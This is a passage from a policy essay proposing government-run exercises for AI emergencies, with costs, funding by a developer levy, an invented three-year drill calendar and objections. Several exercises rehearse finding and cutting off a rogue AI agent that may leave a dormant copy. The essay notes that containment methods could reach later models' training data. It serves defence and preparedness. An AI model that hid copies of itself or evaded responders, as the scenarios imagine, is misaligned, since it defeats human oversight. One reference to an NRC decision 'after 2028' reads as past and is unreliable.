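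Egan and colleagues also recommend talks with China on responding to AI incidents, through a forum of officials, academics and industry. Their precedent is a convention on nuclear emergencies that the United States and the Soviet Union signed after the Chernobyl accident. In a modest first exercise, which would require no secret information, each side would read the same fictional incident, rate its severity on its own scale and compare answers.

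The same report estimates that an expanded CAISI would cost $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10 million that Congress had been providing. Most of that would pay for 100 staff at about $342,000 each, including overheads. A standing exercise office could be much smaller. Twenty people at that rate would cost $6.8 million a year, and if contractors, travel and the exercises themselves doubled that, the total would still be under $14 million. TOPOFF's sponsors spent $21.5 million on the 2005 exercise alone, but that exercise included physical deployments such as moving ambulances.

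If a levy like the one that pays for GridEx funded the program, it would not depend on annual budgets. Split among a dozen frontier developers, the levy would come to a little over $1 million each. But developers that pay will expect a say in the program, so a law should fix the amount and the host agency should control the spending.

### An invented three-year calendar

The following calendar is illustrative and does not describe any government's plans. It assumes that CISA hosts the program and that a law requires the largest developers to take part.

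| When | Exercise | Players | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, spring | Workshop | Developers, CISA, CAISI | Agrees on four severity levels and who declares each one |
| Year 1, autumn | Tabletop exercise with a fictional developer | Incident leads, agency duty officers | Whether players recognise an emergency from the first alert |
| Year 2, winter | Unannounced drill at each developer | The engineers on call | Time from alert to pausing a test run |
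| Year 2, spring | Tabletop exercise on shutdown powers | Government lawyers, developers, hospitals, water companies | Who may order a shutdown, and what it would break |
| Year 2, autumn | Circuit-breaker drill on test systems | Developers, cloud companies | Whether the cut-off trips, and how long recovery takes |
| Year 3, spring | Communications check at an undisclosed hour | All duty officers, including foreign ones | Whether anyone answers |
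| Year 3, autumn | Functional exercise over two days, with a third day a week later | All of the above, two state governments, a team playing the agents | Finding, stopping and verifying, under time pressure |

Players would know the month of the final exercise but not the day. On the third day of the exercise, they would decide whether to reconnect the systems they had cut off, knowing that a dormant copy of the AI might still be in place. The calendar does not include a full-scale exercise, because cutting off real customers for practice would cause the kind of harm the program is meant to limit. The host would publish a summary within three months of each large exercise and begin the next one by checking on the corrections from earlier ones.

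Some exercises would fall outside the calendar:

- **A more dangerous model:** if tests show that a new model has crossed a danger threshold, its developer's on-call staff hold a tabletop exercise before the release.
- **A real incident:** within 60 days of public disclosure, every other developer replays the first 24 hours with its own staff and tools.
- **A missed correction:** a developer that misses a deadline for a serious fault repeats the exercise that revealed it.

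If the rule on real incidents had been in force in 2026, the other developers would have replayed the Hugging Face intrusion by 19 September. Capping unscheduled exercises at two a year per company would limit the fatigue that federal planners complained about in 2007.

### Objections

No agency could run this program tomorrow, but the early part of the calendar needs few people, and a workshop that settles who declares an emergency would be worth holding even if nothing followed. Staffing is a bigger concern later on. If the same CISA staff handle both real incidents and exercises, the exercises will be canceled in a bad year, as FEMA's were in 2020 because of the pandemic. This is a reason to give the program its own office, even a small one.

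Companies would also try to shape the lessons. They know the systems best, and according to the Axios story that Ya Libnan reprinted, their executives already want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. An exercise that concluded that government needed to act faster and companies needed more legal protection would suit them. Outside judges and published times would make it harder for companies to shape the lessons, but the NRC's decision to let plant owners run their own mock attacks after 2028 suggests that these safeguards wouldn't make it impossible.

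The objection that exercises create a false sense of control is harder to answer. A simulated agent is only as clever as the people playing it, and every exercise ends safely and on schedule. A developer could also cite a good result as evidence that its next model is safe to release, even though the exercise tested the staff and not the model. A rule against using results that way would help. So would including some scenarios that players will probably lose, since a team that has failed to find the last copy of an agent is less likely to assume it would always succeed. Some risk would remain, but without exercises officials would form their confidence with no test at all.

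Finally, a published scenario might teach an attacker something. Planners can reduce this risk by inventing the weaknesses, or by using old ones that are already public, as Cyber Storm's planners did. Developers also train AI models on public text, so a detailed account of how responders hunt for a rogue system could end up in a later model's training data. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures might deter a hostile system. If he is right, the host should publish how quickly responders succeeded but not their methods.
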